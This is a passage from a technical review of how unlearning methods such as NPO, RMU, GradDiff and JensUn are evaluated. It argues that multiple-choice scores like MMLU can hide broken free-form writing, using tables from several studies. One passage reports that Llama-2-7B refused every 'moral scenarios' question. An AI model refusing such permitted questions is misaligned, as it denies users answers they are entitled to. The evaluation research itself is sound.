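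Xu and colleagues also looked inside the network for signs of the damage. For a prompt asking for a person's mailing address, they decoded the tokens that each layer would predict. The original model moved from general ideas such as "address" and "location" to part of the answer. The NPO model still produced "address" before the twentieth layer, but after that it only repeated "at". The ReLearn model kept related words without recalling the address. In the models trained with gradient ascent and NPO, the predictions also changed abruptly between layers, not gradually as in the original. Both models still scored within one point of the original on MMLU. The layer analysis shows where the output went wrong on particular prompts, but it does not prove that the seesaw caused it, and they acknowledge that the theory needs more work.

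The studies disagree about the shape of the damaged distribution. Squeezing puts nearly all the probability on one token, which tends to make the text loop. The seesaw can spread the probability over many tokens, and if the spread is even, random sampling produces unconnected words. Both are possible at different stages of training or in different models. In either case, the ranking of the four answer letters on an exam question can stay the same.

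Fan and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with NPO and RMU, then compared the logits of the answer letters A to D with those of the four tokens each model was most likely to write. The NPO model gave the four letters similarly low logits. Its most likely tokens had far higher logits and were fragments of malformed text. This is close to the hypothetical model with almost no option mass, except that the gaps between the letters had also shrunk. The RMU model's logits stayed closer to the original model's, but the letters ranked in a different order.

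Fan and colleagues give an example in which models were asked about a risk in synthesising the genomes of RNA viruses. The original model chose B, the correct answer, and wrote it out in words. Both unlearned models chose D, so a multiple-choice test would count both as successful unlearning. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model produced "@nate@nate@nate@nate@nate" and the RMU model produced "it is not the way it is added by someone". Fan and colleagues warn that this example is "illustrative rather than aggregate evidence", and the question comes from the domain they wanted the models to forget. The example shows that models that choose the same wrong letter can write quite different text, but not how often an unlearned model fails on questions it should still answer.

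The difference between the two models fits their losses. RMU's forget gradient shrinks to zero as the activations reach their target vector, and its loss never acts directly on token probabilities. However, RMU's answer is almost as useless as NPO's, even though its logits looked much less damaged. Next-token logits can therefore look nearly normal even when the model goes on to generate a sentence that makes no sense.

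### How small errors add up

A multiple-choice question with lettered options requires one prediction, but a 200-token answer requires 200, each building on the model's own earlier output. An error that is rare per token can therefore spoil most answers.

Suppose that at each step there is a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ that the model writes a token that ruins the rest of the answer. Suppose also that the steps are independent and the model never recovers. The share of answers that survive $n$ tokens is then

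$$S(n) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

| Chance of derailing at each step | 1 token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 81.9% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.7% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 66.8% | 1.8% |

If a model derails at 2% of generation steps, it finishes fewer than one in fifty 200-token answers without derailing. To finish nine out of ten, it could derail only about once in every 1,900 steps. A 2% rate could lower a multiple-choice score by at most two points, and only if every derailment also turned a correct ranking into a wrong one. The score need not fall at all if the extra probability goes to tokens outside the listed options.

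These rates are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Damage may be concentrated on a few kinds of prompt. If a tenth of prompts had a rate of 20% and the rest had none, the average would still be 2%, but 90% of answers would survive instead of 1.8%. A model may also recover after derailing. With a 2% chance of derailing and a 10% chance of recovering at each later step, about one token in six of a long text would be derailed. Readers would find many such answers poor, but not all of them worthless.

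However, errors can make further errors more likely. A model that has just written "at" three times is continuing a text in which "at" follows "at", and language models are good at continuing patterns. The model can therefore get stuck in a loop permanently, so assuming that steps are independent is too optimistic after the first mistake.

A derailed answer can be made of well-formed words and still be useless because it ends too early. Singh and colleagues asked models to summarise *The Shining* in one snarky sentence, a request unrelated to the historical facts they had removed. The models unlearned with NPO and DPO both answered only "The Shining." A lettered multiple-choice test would miss this failure too.

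Peleg and colleagues trained several models to forget the Challenger disaster, using data in which "Challenger" appeared only in the part to be forgotten. They then asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The answer is L. The JensUn model had learned to refuse with "No idea". Its response began with the same first token, "No", but continued as a fluent, false statement that the word has no double l. The RMU model mostly repeated the word "Answer".

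JensUn++ assigns half of the total loss weight to the first token and divides the other half equally among the rest. In an answer of 21 tokens, the first counts twenty times as much as any later one, whereas JensUn weights them all equally. JensUn++ favors the first token because losses computed with teacher forcing include positions that the model may never reach when it generates text on its own. If it starts with the wrong token, it cannot benefit from having learned how the correct answer continues. Peleg and colleagues write that a first-token deviation "propagates irreversibly through the sequence".

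"Irreversibly" is too strong as a general rule, since a healthy model can often start a correct answer in several ways. The idea makes more sense for a short refusal or factual answer, where the first word may settle the whole reply. It also would not be enough to fix the "No" example, which went wrong after a first token that matched the refusal. For later positions, JensUn++ sometimes gives the model the beginning of the original answer during training and teaches it to switch to a refusal from there, so the model learns to continue from text that has already gone wrong. That text still comes from a stored answer rather than from the model's own mistakes.

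In a test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gibberish rate on forget questions was 77.2% for JensUn and 0% for JensUn++. JensUn scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 58.9% compared with 57.8%. The test does not show how much the first-token weight contributed to the drop in gibberish, because JensUn++ also uses a more natural refusal, balances the losses differently and trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer.

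## How far apart are the two kinds of score on the same unlearned models?

Several teams have run both kinds of test on the same unlearned models. Some models keep the original model's MMLU score but can barely write. In others, both the MMLU score and the writing collapse. In a few, the MMLU score collapses but the model can still hold a conversation.

### The same MMLU score, very different answers

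The SimNPO and JensUn models that tied at 57.7% on MMLU come from a comparison of eight unlearning methods by Singh and colleagues. They used each method to remove the LPF facts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They tuned the learning rate and the retain weight, then tested the resulting models on MMLU and on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. In the table below, forget accuracy is the share of forget questions that the model still answered correctly in at least one of many rewordings. The repetition score is an entropy of the two- and three-token sequences in the AlpacaEval answers, so a low value means heavy repetition.

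| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 2.0 | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |
| KL towards a refusal | 1.0 | 58.1 | 600 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 58.5 | 628 | 0.42 |
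| RMU | 12.0 | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |

Six of the eight models score between 57.5% and 58.5% on MMLU, one to two points below the original. Their win rates range from 0.10 to 0.48. A score near 58% on a test as long as MMLU has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so much of the spread among the six could be noise. GradDiff, NPO, KL and DPO rank in the same order on both tests, so the order is not entirely random. But the models at 57.5% and 58.5% are only one point apart on MMLU, while one has about half the win rate of the other. RMU lost far more on MMLU than any of the six, yet it has a higher win rate than four of them.

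Win rates are noisy too. When Singh and colleagues doubled JensUn's training steps, its win rate rose from 0.48 to 0.53. They don't expect unlearning to improve a model's answers, so differences of about 0.05 probably mean little. The gap between SimNPO and JensUn is more than seven times as large.

SimNPO's model could still produce facts, answering 50.4% of the retain questions correctly in its own words, compared with 60.1% for the original model. Those questions only call for a single date, name or place, but many AlpacaEval prompts call for a longer reply, and the model repeated itself on those.

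The same team ran a second comparison on RWKU, where they made Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) forget ten famous people at once. The table leaves out two methods that forgot very little.

| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.6 | 63.4 | 708 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.3 | 57.2 | 69 | 0.01 |
| GradDiff | 22.1 | 61.6 | 612 | 0.42 |
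| DPO | 42.0 | 61.9 | 722 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 50.4 | 62.8 | 738 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 42.7 | 62.6 | 717 | 0.47 |
| JensUn | 6.1 | 63.2 | 694 | 0.52 |

After gradient ascent, the model lost almost every comparison with the original model and answered at most 2% of the retain questions correctly. Its MMLU score was 57.2%, which many papers would report as a moderate loss from unlearning.

The DPO model failed differently. Its repetition score was slightly better than the original model's, so it was not looping, but its win rate was only 0.20. Its accuracy on retain questions in question-and-answer form also fell from 60.8% to 24.4%. A model that had learned to refuse too many questions would produce this pattern, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm that explanation.

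The closest match on MMLU comes from experiments with books. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, wanted to know what happens when a developer receives one removal request after another. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten books from Project Gutenberg and then made it forget six of them in turn, running MMLU and MT-Bench after each. They also gave the model passages from 100 other books and measured how many words its continuation shared with the real one (ROUGE-1). These are the results for GradDiff:

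| Books removed | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Word overlap on other books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.70 | 7.46 | 0.246 |
| Four | 60.42 | 7.24 | 0.233 |
| Five | 60.63 | 2.84 | 0.049 |
| Six | 60.70 | 2.68 | 0.049 |

Removing the fifth book, *Pride and Prejudice*, lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 4.4 points, while its MMLU score rose slightly. After the sixth book was removed, the MMLU score was exactly the same as at the start. The judge is unlikely to explain the MT-Bench drop, because word overlap, which is measured without a judge, collapsed at the same step.

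### Reading the probabilities instead of ranking them

Tests other than free-form generation can also find this kind of damage. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) scored unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B in three ways on the same task. The forget set was WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. The task, MMLU-P, consists of MMLU questions with part of the text replaced by something from the forgotten field. For example, a question about what a keloid is (a firm mass of scar tissue) has "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option. The correct answer is unchanged and harmless.

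The team first computed accuracy by ranking the options. They then computed the log-probability of the correct answer's letter and text together on 500 examples. Finally, they had each model write the answer in at most 32 tokens. They counted an output as degenerate if it was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. ROUGE-L in the table measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

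| Method | Accuracy (%) | Log-probability of the correct answer | ROUGE-L (%) | Degenerate outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | −3.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.2 | −435.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GradDiff | 47.3 | −673.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 46.7 | −39.8 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | −8.3 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| RA² | 56.9 | −8.2 | 16.2 | 0.2 |

RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training. RA² is the team's own method, which moves the activations for forget texts towards those of nearby retain texts instead of in a random direction.

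GradDiff and RMU-LAT differ by less than one point in accuracy, but GradDiff produced degenerate output on every prompt and RMU-LAT on one prompt in 500. The accuracy figures are averages over ten training runs. GradDiff's runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the GradDiff model that wrote the 500 answers may have had a somewhat different accuracy. But GradDiff's average is more than three standard deviations above chance, so that model is unlikely to have ranked the answer choices at random.

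A log-probability of −673 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-292}$, compared with about 3% for the original model. Measured by log-probability, GradDiff did more damage than gradient ascent, even though its accuracy was 21 points higher. This resembles the hypothetical model whose answer letters all become improbable but keep their order.

These log-probabilities come from teacher forcing, as in option-likelihood scoring, and require no text generation. So in this case the test missed the damage because it ranked the probabilities and discarded their size. A tester who had the original model could have found the damage by comparing the two models' log-probabilities, which the scoring program already computes, at least when it scores full answers.

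Log-probability only roughly predicts how bad the text will be. RMU-LAT had a very low average of −39.8, yet almost none of its outputs were degenerate. A few extremely unlikely answers can greatly lower such an average. The 32-token limit may also hide loops that begin later in an answer.

A second task made the prompts harder by placing a solved WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question. RMU's ranking accuracy then fell to 29.5%, close to guessing, while the original model scored 55.9%. The crude text check missed this damage, counting none of RMU's 500 outputs as degenerate.

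Text can pass such a check and still be useless. In an example from the same paper, the prompt mentioned a biosecurity review and then asked which blood cells carry oxygen. The original model answered correctly. The model unlearned with RMU wrote about "a group of people who, in 2019, were involved in three Serous accidents". This has nothing to do with the question, but it passes the check because it is neither empty nor repetitive.

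### How much of the damage reaches MMLU

The table below lists five models from these experiments whose writing had largely broken down. The last column gives the share of the original model's MMLU margin over 25% that each model kept.

| Model | Method and forget set | Free-form result | MMLU before and after (%) | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GradDiff, six books | MT-Bench 2.68, from 7.46 | 60.7, 60.7 | 100% |
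| Llama-3.2-3B | SimNPO, LPF | Win rate 0.10 | 59.6, 57.7 | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini | Gradient ascent, RWKU | Win rate 0.01 | 63.4, 57.2 | 84% |
| Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, WMDP | All outputs degenerate on MMLU-P | 58.1, 50.8 | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gradient ascent, LPF | Win rate 0.00 | 59.6, 23.4 | None |

These cases were chosen because the models' writing failed, so they don't show how often unlearned models fail this way. They do show that equally poor writing can occur with almost any MMLU score. Gradient ascent appears twice with nearly the same win rate, but one model kept most of its MMLU margin and the other kept none. The two experiments used different base models, forget sets and settings, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

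Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biology material, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. They measured retained ability with multiple-choice tests from MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MathQA. They also used two free-form tests, IFEval (instruction following) and GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems). They concluded that methods like NPO do about as well as methods like RMU on the multiple-choice tests, but much worse on the free-form ones.

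In another experiment in the same paper, MMLU did reflect NPO's damage. The team compressed WMDP-unlearned models to lower numerical precision to see whether forgotten knowledge came back. Before compression, the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU, 21 points above guessing, and the RMU model scored 60%, 35 points above guessing. The NPO model also scored 46% at both lower precisions, so the figure was not an accident of one test run. Anyone choosing between the two models by MMLU score would have picked the one that writes better text.

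Averaging MMLU with two other multiple-choice tests may have made the methods look more alike than MMLU alone does. A weaker version of the claim, that NPO loses much more on free-form tests than on multiple choice, fits the evidence better. The clearest support comes from a repeat of the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from a different developer:

| Method | MMLU (%) | MathQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
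|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 72 | 51 | 0 | 14 |
| RMU | 76 | 53 | 90 | 45 |

The two models' scores are four points apart on MMLU and two on MathQA. On GSM8K, which also tests mathematics but requires a written solution, they are 90 points apart. Both models are unlearned, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the original model's ability to follow instructions the RMU model lost.

NPO's model kept some ability to write. When Fan and colleagues asked it the WMDP questions without options, 28% of its answers implied the correct one. The prompts began with two examples of a concise answer, whereas a GSM8K problem usually takes several steps of working. A model that tends to go wrong after a few words could do tolerably on short answers and fail every long one, but the experiment did not test whether this happened.

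### How the choice of test changes the ranking of methods

Among the twelve methods, the assessment of DPO changes most between the two kinds of score. DPO does not do clearly better than NPO and its relatives on MMLU, and Fan and colleagues note that researchers had concluded from such results that it offered no advantage in retained ability. On IFEval and GSM8K, however, the DPO model stayed close to the original, while those other methods badly damaged text generation.

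Another refusal method, IDK+AP, did much worse than DPO, even though both train the model to decline forget questions and keep its normal answers elsewhere. Fan and colleagues suspect that IDK+AP trains the model too strongly to give the refusal, while DPO only trains it to prefer the refusal to the true answer. When they tested this by running DPO briefly before switching to IDK+AP, the model kept more of its abilities. They treat the result as a clue about the cause rather than a general fix, because they tried it on only one pair of methods.

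Earlier evidence that TAR retained ability on WMDP was multiple choice only. Fan and colleagues, who did not develop TAR, found that it did markedly worse than RMU on the free-form tests. None of TAR's written answers to the forget questions implied the correct answer, compared with 16% for RMU. That zero is weak evidence that TAR removed the knowledge selectively, because TAR also declined on harmless tasks, and a model that has trouble writing anything would score zero too.

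For similar reasons, the paper's overall ranking is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to know whether a model can still write. Fan and colleagues rank the methods by multiple-choice forgetting, free-form forgetting, multiple-choice ability and free-form ability, then average the four ranks. RMU comes first overall, SimNPO is the best of the methods related to gradient ascent and NPO, and DPO is the best of those that teach refusals. But half of each average rewards failure on forget questions, and a model that writes junk fails those questions completely. SimNPO, for example, scored 0.00 on free-form forgetting, the best possible result.

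The free-form result for NPO+IRM, a version of NPO hardened against later training, also needs care because the method uses GSM8K problems during unlearning. A good GSM8K score would show that the training protected that skill, but not necessarily that other kinds of writing survived. On the other hand, members of the team had developed SimNPO and both hardened versions of NPO, yet they ranked RMU, another group's method, first.

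Other rankings have favoured the method proposed in the same paper. JensUn had the highest win rate in both of Singh and colleagues' comparisons, and RA² came out ahead in most of Ling and colleagues' tests of harmless questions near the forgotten topic. When Ling and colleagues ran JensUn on WMDP, the MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 24.0% on Zephyr-7B and from 72.9% to 26.1% on Qwen3-8B.

It is unclear why JensUn did poorly there. The WMDP forget set is running text, while LPF uses questions and short answers, but JensUn had worked well on RWKU, whose forget set is also running text. The settings may have suited JensUn poorly. Teams have an incentive to tune their own method carefully and seldom give a rival's method the same attention.

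SimNPO's results also varied within a single team's work, with a win rate of 0.10 on LPF and 0.47 on RWKU. A developer would consider SimNPO safe for the model's writing after reading only the RWKU results, but would rule it out after reading only the LPF results. Developers would do better to run free-form tests on the model they intend to release.

### When MMLU collapses and conversation survives

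In the results so far, the writing has usually been worse than the MMLU score suggests, but it can also be better. Ling and colleagues had the original Qwen3-8B and unlearned versions of it answer TruthfulQA questions in their own words, then used an entailment model to check whether the answers were truthful. The original model scored 34.9. GradDiff's model scored 12.0 on this test and 53.1% on MMLU. JensUn's model scored higher on the written test, at 20.0, but its MMLU score was 26.1%, barely above guessing. RMU lowered the MMLU score by almost 16 points but the written truthfulness score by only two.

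A sharper contrast appears in the book experiments. Dou and colleagues repeated them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this time removing all ten books. The results after the eighth, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, were as follows:

| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.2 | 8.18 | 0.740 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.7 | 7.72 | 0.520 |
| GradDiff | 61.1 | 4.40 | 0.526 |
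| Task vector | 35.2 | 7.93 | 0.572 |
| NPO | 57.8 | 8.07 | 0.693 |
| SSU | 62.6 | 8.23 | 0.725 |

The task-vector method trains the model on a book and then subtracts the resulting change in its parameters. SSU (stable sequential unlearning), the team's own method, refines this by changing only the parameters most relevant to the book.

Gradient ascent left the model with an MMLU score close to chance and an MT-Bench score less than half a point below the original's. The pattern held across repeated measurements, with MMLU falling from 58.2% after one book to 31.0% after five and 20.0% after ten, while MT-Bench fell only from 8.17 to 7.43. The task-vector model showed a similar pattern until the ninth book, when the quality of its text also collapsed.

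Gradient ascent does not always produce this pattern. On Mistral-7B, three rounds of gradient ascent had the opposite result, leaving MMLU at 60.5% but cutting MT-Bench from 7.46 to 3.91. The paper reports zero on every measure after the fourth book.

The way the team marked MMLU may explain part of the contrast. They used the usual prompt with five solved examples, but some of the scores do not seem to come from ranking the options. The task-vector model scores 0 on MMLU after the ninth book, whereas ranking would leave even a completely broken model at about 25%. Some zeros may be placeholders for collapsed models, since the same tables contain MT-Bench scores of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. That would not explain gradient ascent's score of 20%, which is also suspiciously low for guessing. Both scores would make sense if the program looked for a letter in the model's written output and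 marked everything else wrong. In that case, gradient ascent may have damaged the model's tendency to reply with just a letter more than its knowledge of the answers.

If so, the contrast for GradDiff is still large, but it is between short, tightly guided answers and long ones. The GradDiff models would have been able to write one correct letter after five examples but unable to sustain a conversation.

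The prompt format could also matter, because an MMLU prompt is an exam paper to continue and an MT-Bench prompt is a chat request. During unlearning, Dou and colleagues trained the models on 100-token passages from a book, each paired with the 100 tokens that followed, and gradient ascent penalized correct continuations. This could conceivably have harmed the models' handling of exam papers more than chat requests. Asking the same MMLU questions in chat form would test this.

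A third possibility is that unlearning damaged the model's ability to answer by letter, which could happen even if it still ranks the options correctly. A model may retain the fact that Mercury has the shortest year but no longer connect that answer with the letter B, or it may have come to favour one letter regardless of the question. Moving the correct answers to another position would reveal a fixed preference. Scoring the text of the answers without letters would help to show whether the model retained the knowledge.

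The model may also have lost the knowledge itself. MT-Bench covers academic subjects less widely than MMLU, so a fluent model could forget a good deal of law or chemistry before a judge noticed in a general conversation. In that case, the drop in MMLU would reflect a real loss of knowledge, and the high MT-Bench score would be misleading. The published scores don't show which of these four explanations is correct, and more than one may be.

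A plausible cause of GradDiff's low MT-Bench score is the third loss that Dou and colleagues' version adds to gradient ascent and a retain loss. This loss trains the model to answer passages from the forgotten book with unrelated text. After several rounds, the model may have learned to give irrelevant replies more generally, which would ruin a conversation without changing which answer letter it gives the highest probability.

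The Llama model's continuations of other books fit this explanation. Their word overlap with the real text was 0.239 after eight books, about the same as the original model's 0.235, so the model could still continue a story when it had trouble with conversation. But unrelated English passages share many common words, so this measure would miss moderate damage. On Mistral-7B, GradDiff ruined both story continuation and conversation.

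### Opposite failures with the same average

The combined score in the last table follows the formula that Dou and colleagues use for general language ability,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(M + \frac{B}{10}\right)$$

where $M$ is the MMLU score as a fraction and $B$ is the MT-Bench score. After eight books, GradDiff gets 0.526 and gradient ascent 0.520. On a chart of this measure, the two models would be almost indistinguishable. One answers exam questions nearly as well as the original and converses badly, and the other does the reverse.

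The near-tie is partly due to the scales. Guessing scores about 0.25 on MMLU, while the worst possible MT-Bench score contributes only 0.10. If each test is rescaled so that its floor is 0 and the original model scores 1, GradDiff scores 0.88 on MMLU and 0.47 on MT-Bench, for an average of 0.68. Gradient ascent scores 0.04 and 0.94, for an average of 0.49. The models no longer tie, but gradient ascent now appears clearly worse even though it is better at conversation.

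Fan and colleagues combine tests of the same kind with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lowest score. The harmonic mean of Dou and colleagues' two unscaled scores is 0.51 for GradDiff and 0.40 for gradient ascent. This method makes a severe failure easier to notice, but readers still can't tell from either number whether the model got worse at answering exam questions or at conversation.

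## Do option rankings and written answers also disagree in models that were never unlearned?

Option rankings and written answers also disagree in models that were never unlearned. For one ordinary chat model, the two scores on the same exam differ by more than 20 points. Written answers usually score higher than option rankings in healthy models, but they scored lower in most of the unlearned models above. A researcher who tests only the unlearned model may therefore blame unlearning for a gap that already existed, or miss real damage because the two scores happen to match.

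### Chat models that do not begin with a letter

Two studies compared the methods question by question. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU questions to six chat models and told them to reply with a single letter. They recorded the answer letter with the highest probability as the reply's first token, then let the model write and used a trained classifier to identify which option it chose in its text. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on some of these models and on Gemma-7B, shown in the last row below. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two methods recorded different answers.

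| Model | Mismatch (%) | MMLU, first letter (%) | MMLU, written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |

The written answers did better in every row. A likely reason is that many replies don't open with a letter. The Llama 2 models start with a space, and Gemma usually repeats "Answer:" before giving its answer, so the letter probabilities at the first token describe a reply that the model would seldom give. *Look at the Text* also tried using the probabilities at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, but this made the answers taken from them only slightly more robust.

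Refusals can lower a model's written score without affecting its ranking score. Llama-2-7B declined every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written score there was zero, although ranking the options still produced an answer to each one. On survey questions about public issues, the same model's mismatch rate reached 66.2%, partly because it refused to answer about half of them.

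Two scoring methods can produce similar accuracy but disagree on many questions. Mistral-7B v0.2's two scores are 0.4 points apart, yet the methods recorded different answers on a tenth of the questions. Written scores are also somewhat uncertain, since Llama-2-7B has the same first-letter score in the two papers but written scores of 41.0% and 43.1%.

These models are old and mostly small, and the prompts had no solved examples to encourage a bare letter. But newer models still start replies with something other than an answer letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) counted how often the most probable first token in the whole vocabulary was an answer letter. They then repeated the test with an answer stem, a phrase ending in "my answer is:" that the tester puts at the start of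 the model's reply.

| Model | MMLU, letters only (%) | Top token is a letter (%) | Top token is a letter, with stem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 9.5 | 99.3 |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4 | 10.7 | 41.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1 | 27.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9 | 85.9 | 97.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1%, although its most probable opening was a letter on fewer than one question in ten. This resembles the hypothetical damaged model that ranked B first and wrote junk, but Llama-3.1-8B is healthy and was probably about to write a sentence, because it almost always continued with a letter once the stem was in place. It is also normal for a model to put nearly all its probability on one first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma4-31B gives one opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems.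 Forcing it to start with a less likely token barely changed how often it reached the right answer.

The stem is also an easy check for unlearned models, but the original model has to be tested with it too. Phi-4, which was never unlearned, reached only 41.2% with the stem, so the same score after unlearning would not show that unlearning had done damage. For Gemma-2-9B, the stem raised the MMLU score itself from 33.9% to 72.1%. A stem could therefore help show whether the Llama model that still conversed well after gradient ascent had lost only the habit of answering by letter. On Zephyr-7B, which many WMDP experiments use, the stem added only 1.3 points. If an unlearned Zephyr gained much more than that, the problem probably came from unlearning.

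The two methods can also agree completely. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models reading-comprehension questions. The top-ranked option matched the written answer every time the researchers could identify one.

They also tested whether a ranking is informative when the listed options have almost no probability. In one prompt, the models gave "True" and "False" a combined median probability below one in ten million, because they were about to write something else. Comparing those two words still helped to tell the models' correct answers from their wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the comparison scored 0.66 on MMLU questions and 0.86 on trivia. In another prompt, a forecast computed from similarly improbable options scored 0.49, about chance. A ranking of very improbable options can therefore reflect real knowledge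 or nothing at all, and their total probability isn't enough to tell which.

### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't write

Reply format explains only part of the difference, because recognising an answer in a list is also easier than producing it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer questions about it in two wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

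When the models had to produce the answer without seeing options, they did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed that order, and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models wrote their multiple-choice answers too, so the difference between the two formats comes from showing the options, not from ranking probabilities. Removing the options from an exam can therefore lower the score of a model that was never unlearned.

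*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a more extreme disagreement between rankings and written answers. The researchers asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then compared how often different scoring methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A small classifier using the model's internal activations did this about 40% better, in relative terms, than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

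MMLU scoring uses no such classifier, so these figures don't measure how much option-likelihood scoring overstates what a model can write. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples has a very low probability, and a ranking by probability would normally place it below the wrong answers the model generates most often. The result on a multiple-choice question therefore depends on whether those wrong answers are among the options.

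In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Stellantis" and "BMW engines" were both close to zero. If a test listed only Volvo, Stellantis and BMW engines, Gemma would be marked correct, even though it writes "BMW" about three times in four. If the list also included BMW, the same probabilities would be marked wrong.

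### Compressed models: the same score from different answers

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters at lower precision, and they usually justify this by showing that benchmark accuracy has barely changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared individual answers before and after compression. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

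*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) expresses the relation in a formula. If $V$ of $N$ answers flip and a share $f$ of the flips are improvements, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

When half the flips are improvements, accuracy stays the same however many there are.

Surprisingly many flips turn wrong answers into right ones, given that only one option is correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top option's lead over the runner-up. In Llama-2-70B, the lead averaged 0.758 on questions the model got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started at 60% accuracy would lose 3.0 points from changed right answers and regain about 1.8 if a third of the changed wrong answers became right. Its accuracy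 would drop by only about 1.2 points, although nearly 5% of its answers had switched between right and wrong.

Compression made the writing somewhat worse. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 on MT-Bench before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, depending on the scheme. The judge's scores are noisy, since one scheme appeared to raise the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 0.35. All six comparisons for the 70B model also share one baseline score, so if that score was high by chance, every scheme would look bad. But Yi-34B's score also fell under all five schemes tested on it, and reading the answers by hand revealed specific failures. When told to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit model capitalised the second word of each sentence instead. These losses are far smaller than the collapse that GradDiff caused in Mistral-7B in the book experiments.

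Dutta and colleagues conclude that testers should measure a compressed model's distance from the original as well as its ability, because its purpose is to behave like the original. The same argument applies to an unlearned model, which should behave like the original outside the forget set. Counting flips on retain questions would reveal changes that leave the MMLU score the same.

However, flips still depend only on which option ranks first, so the hypothetical model whose letters all became a hundred times less likely has none. The KL divergence between the two models' complete next-token distributions does reflect the damage. It is zero for identical models and more than 4.3 in that example. But values measured on different texts are not directly comparable. Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed configurations, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*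 (2026) found that the same divergence meant fewer changed tokens on mathematics problems than on ordinary text.

### Edited models: tests that supply the answer

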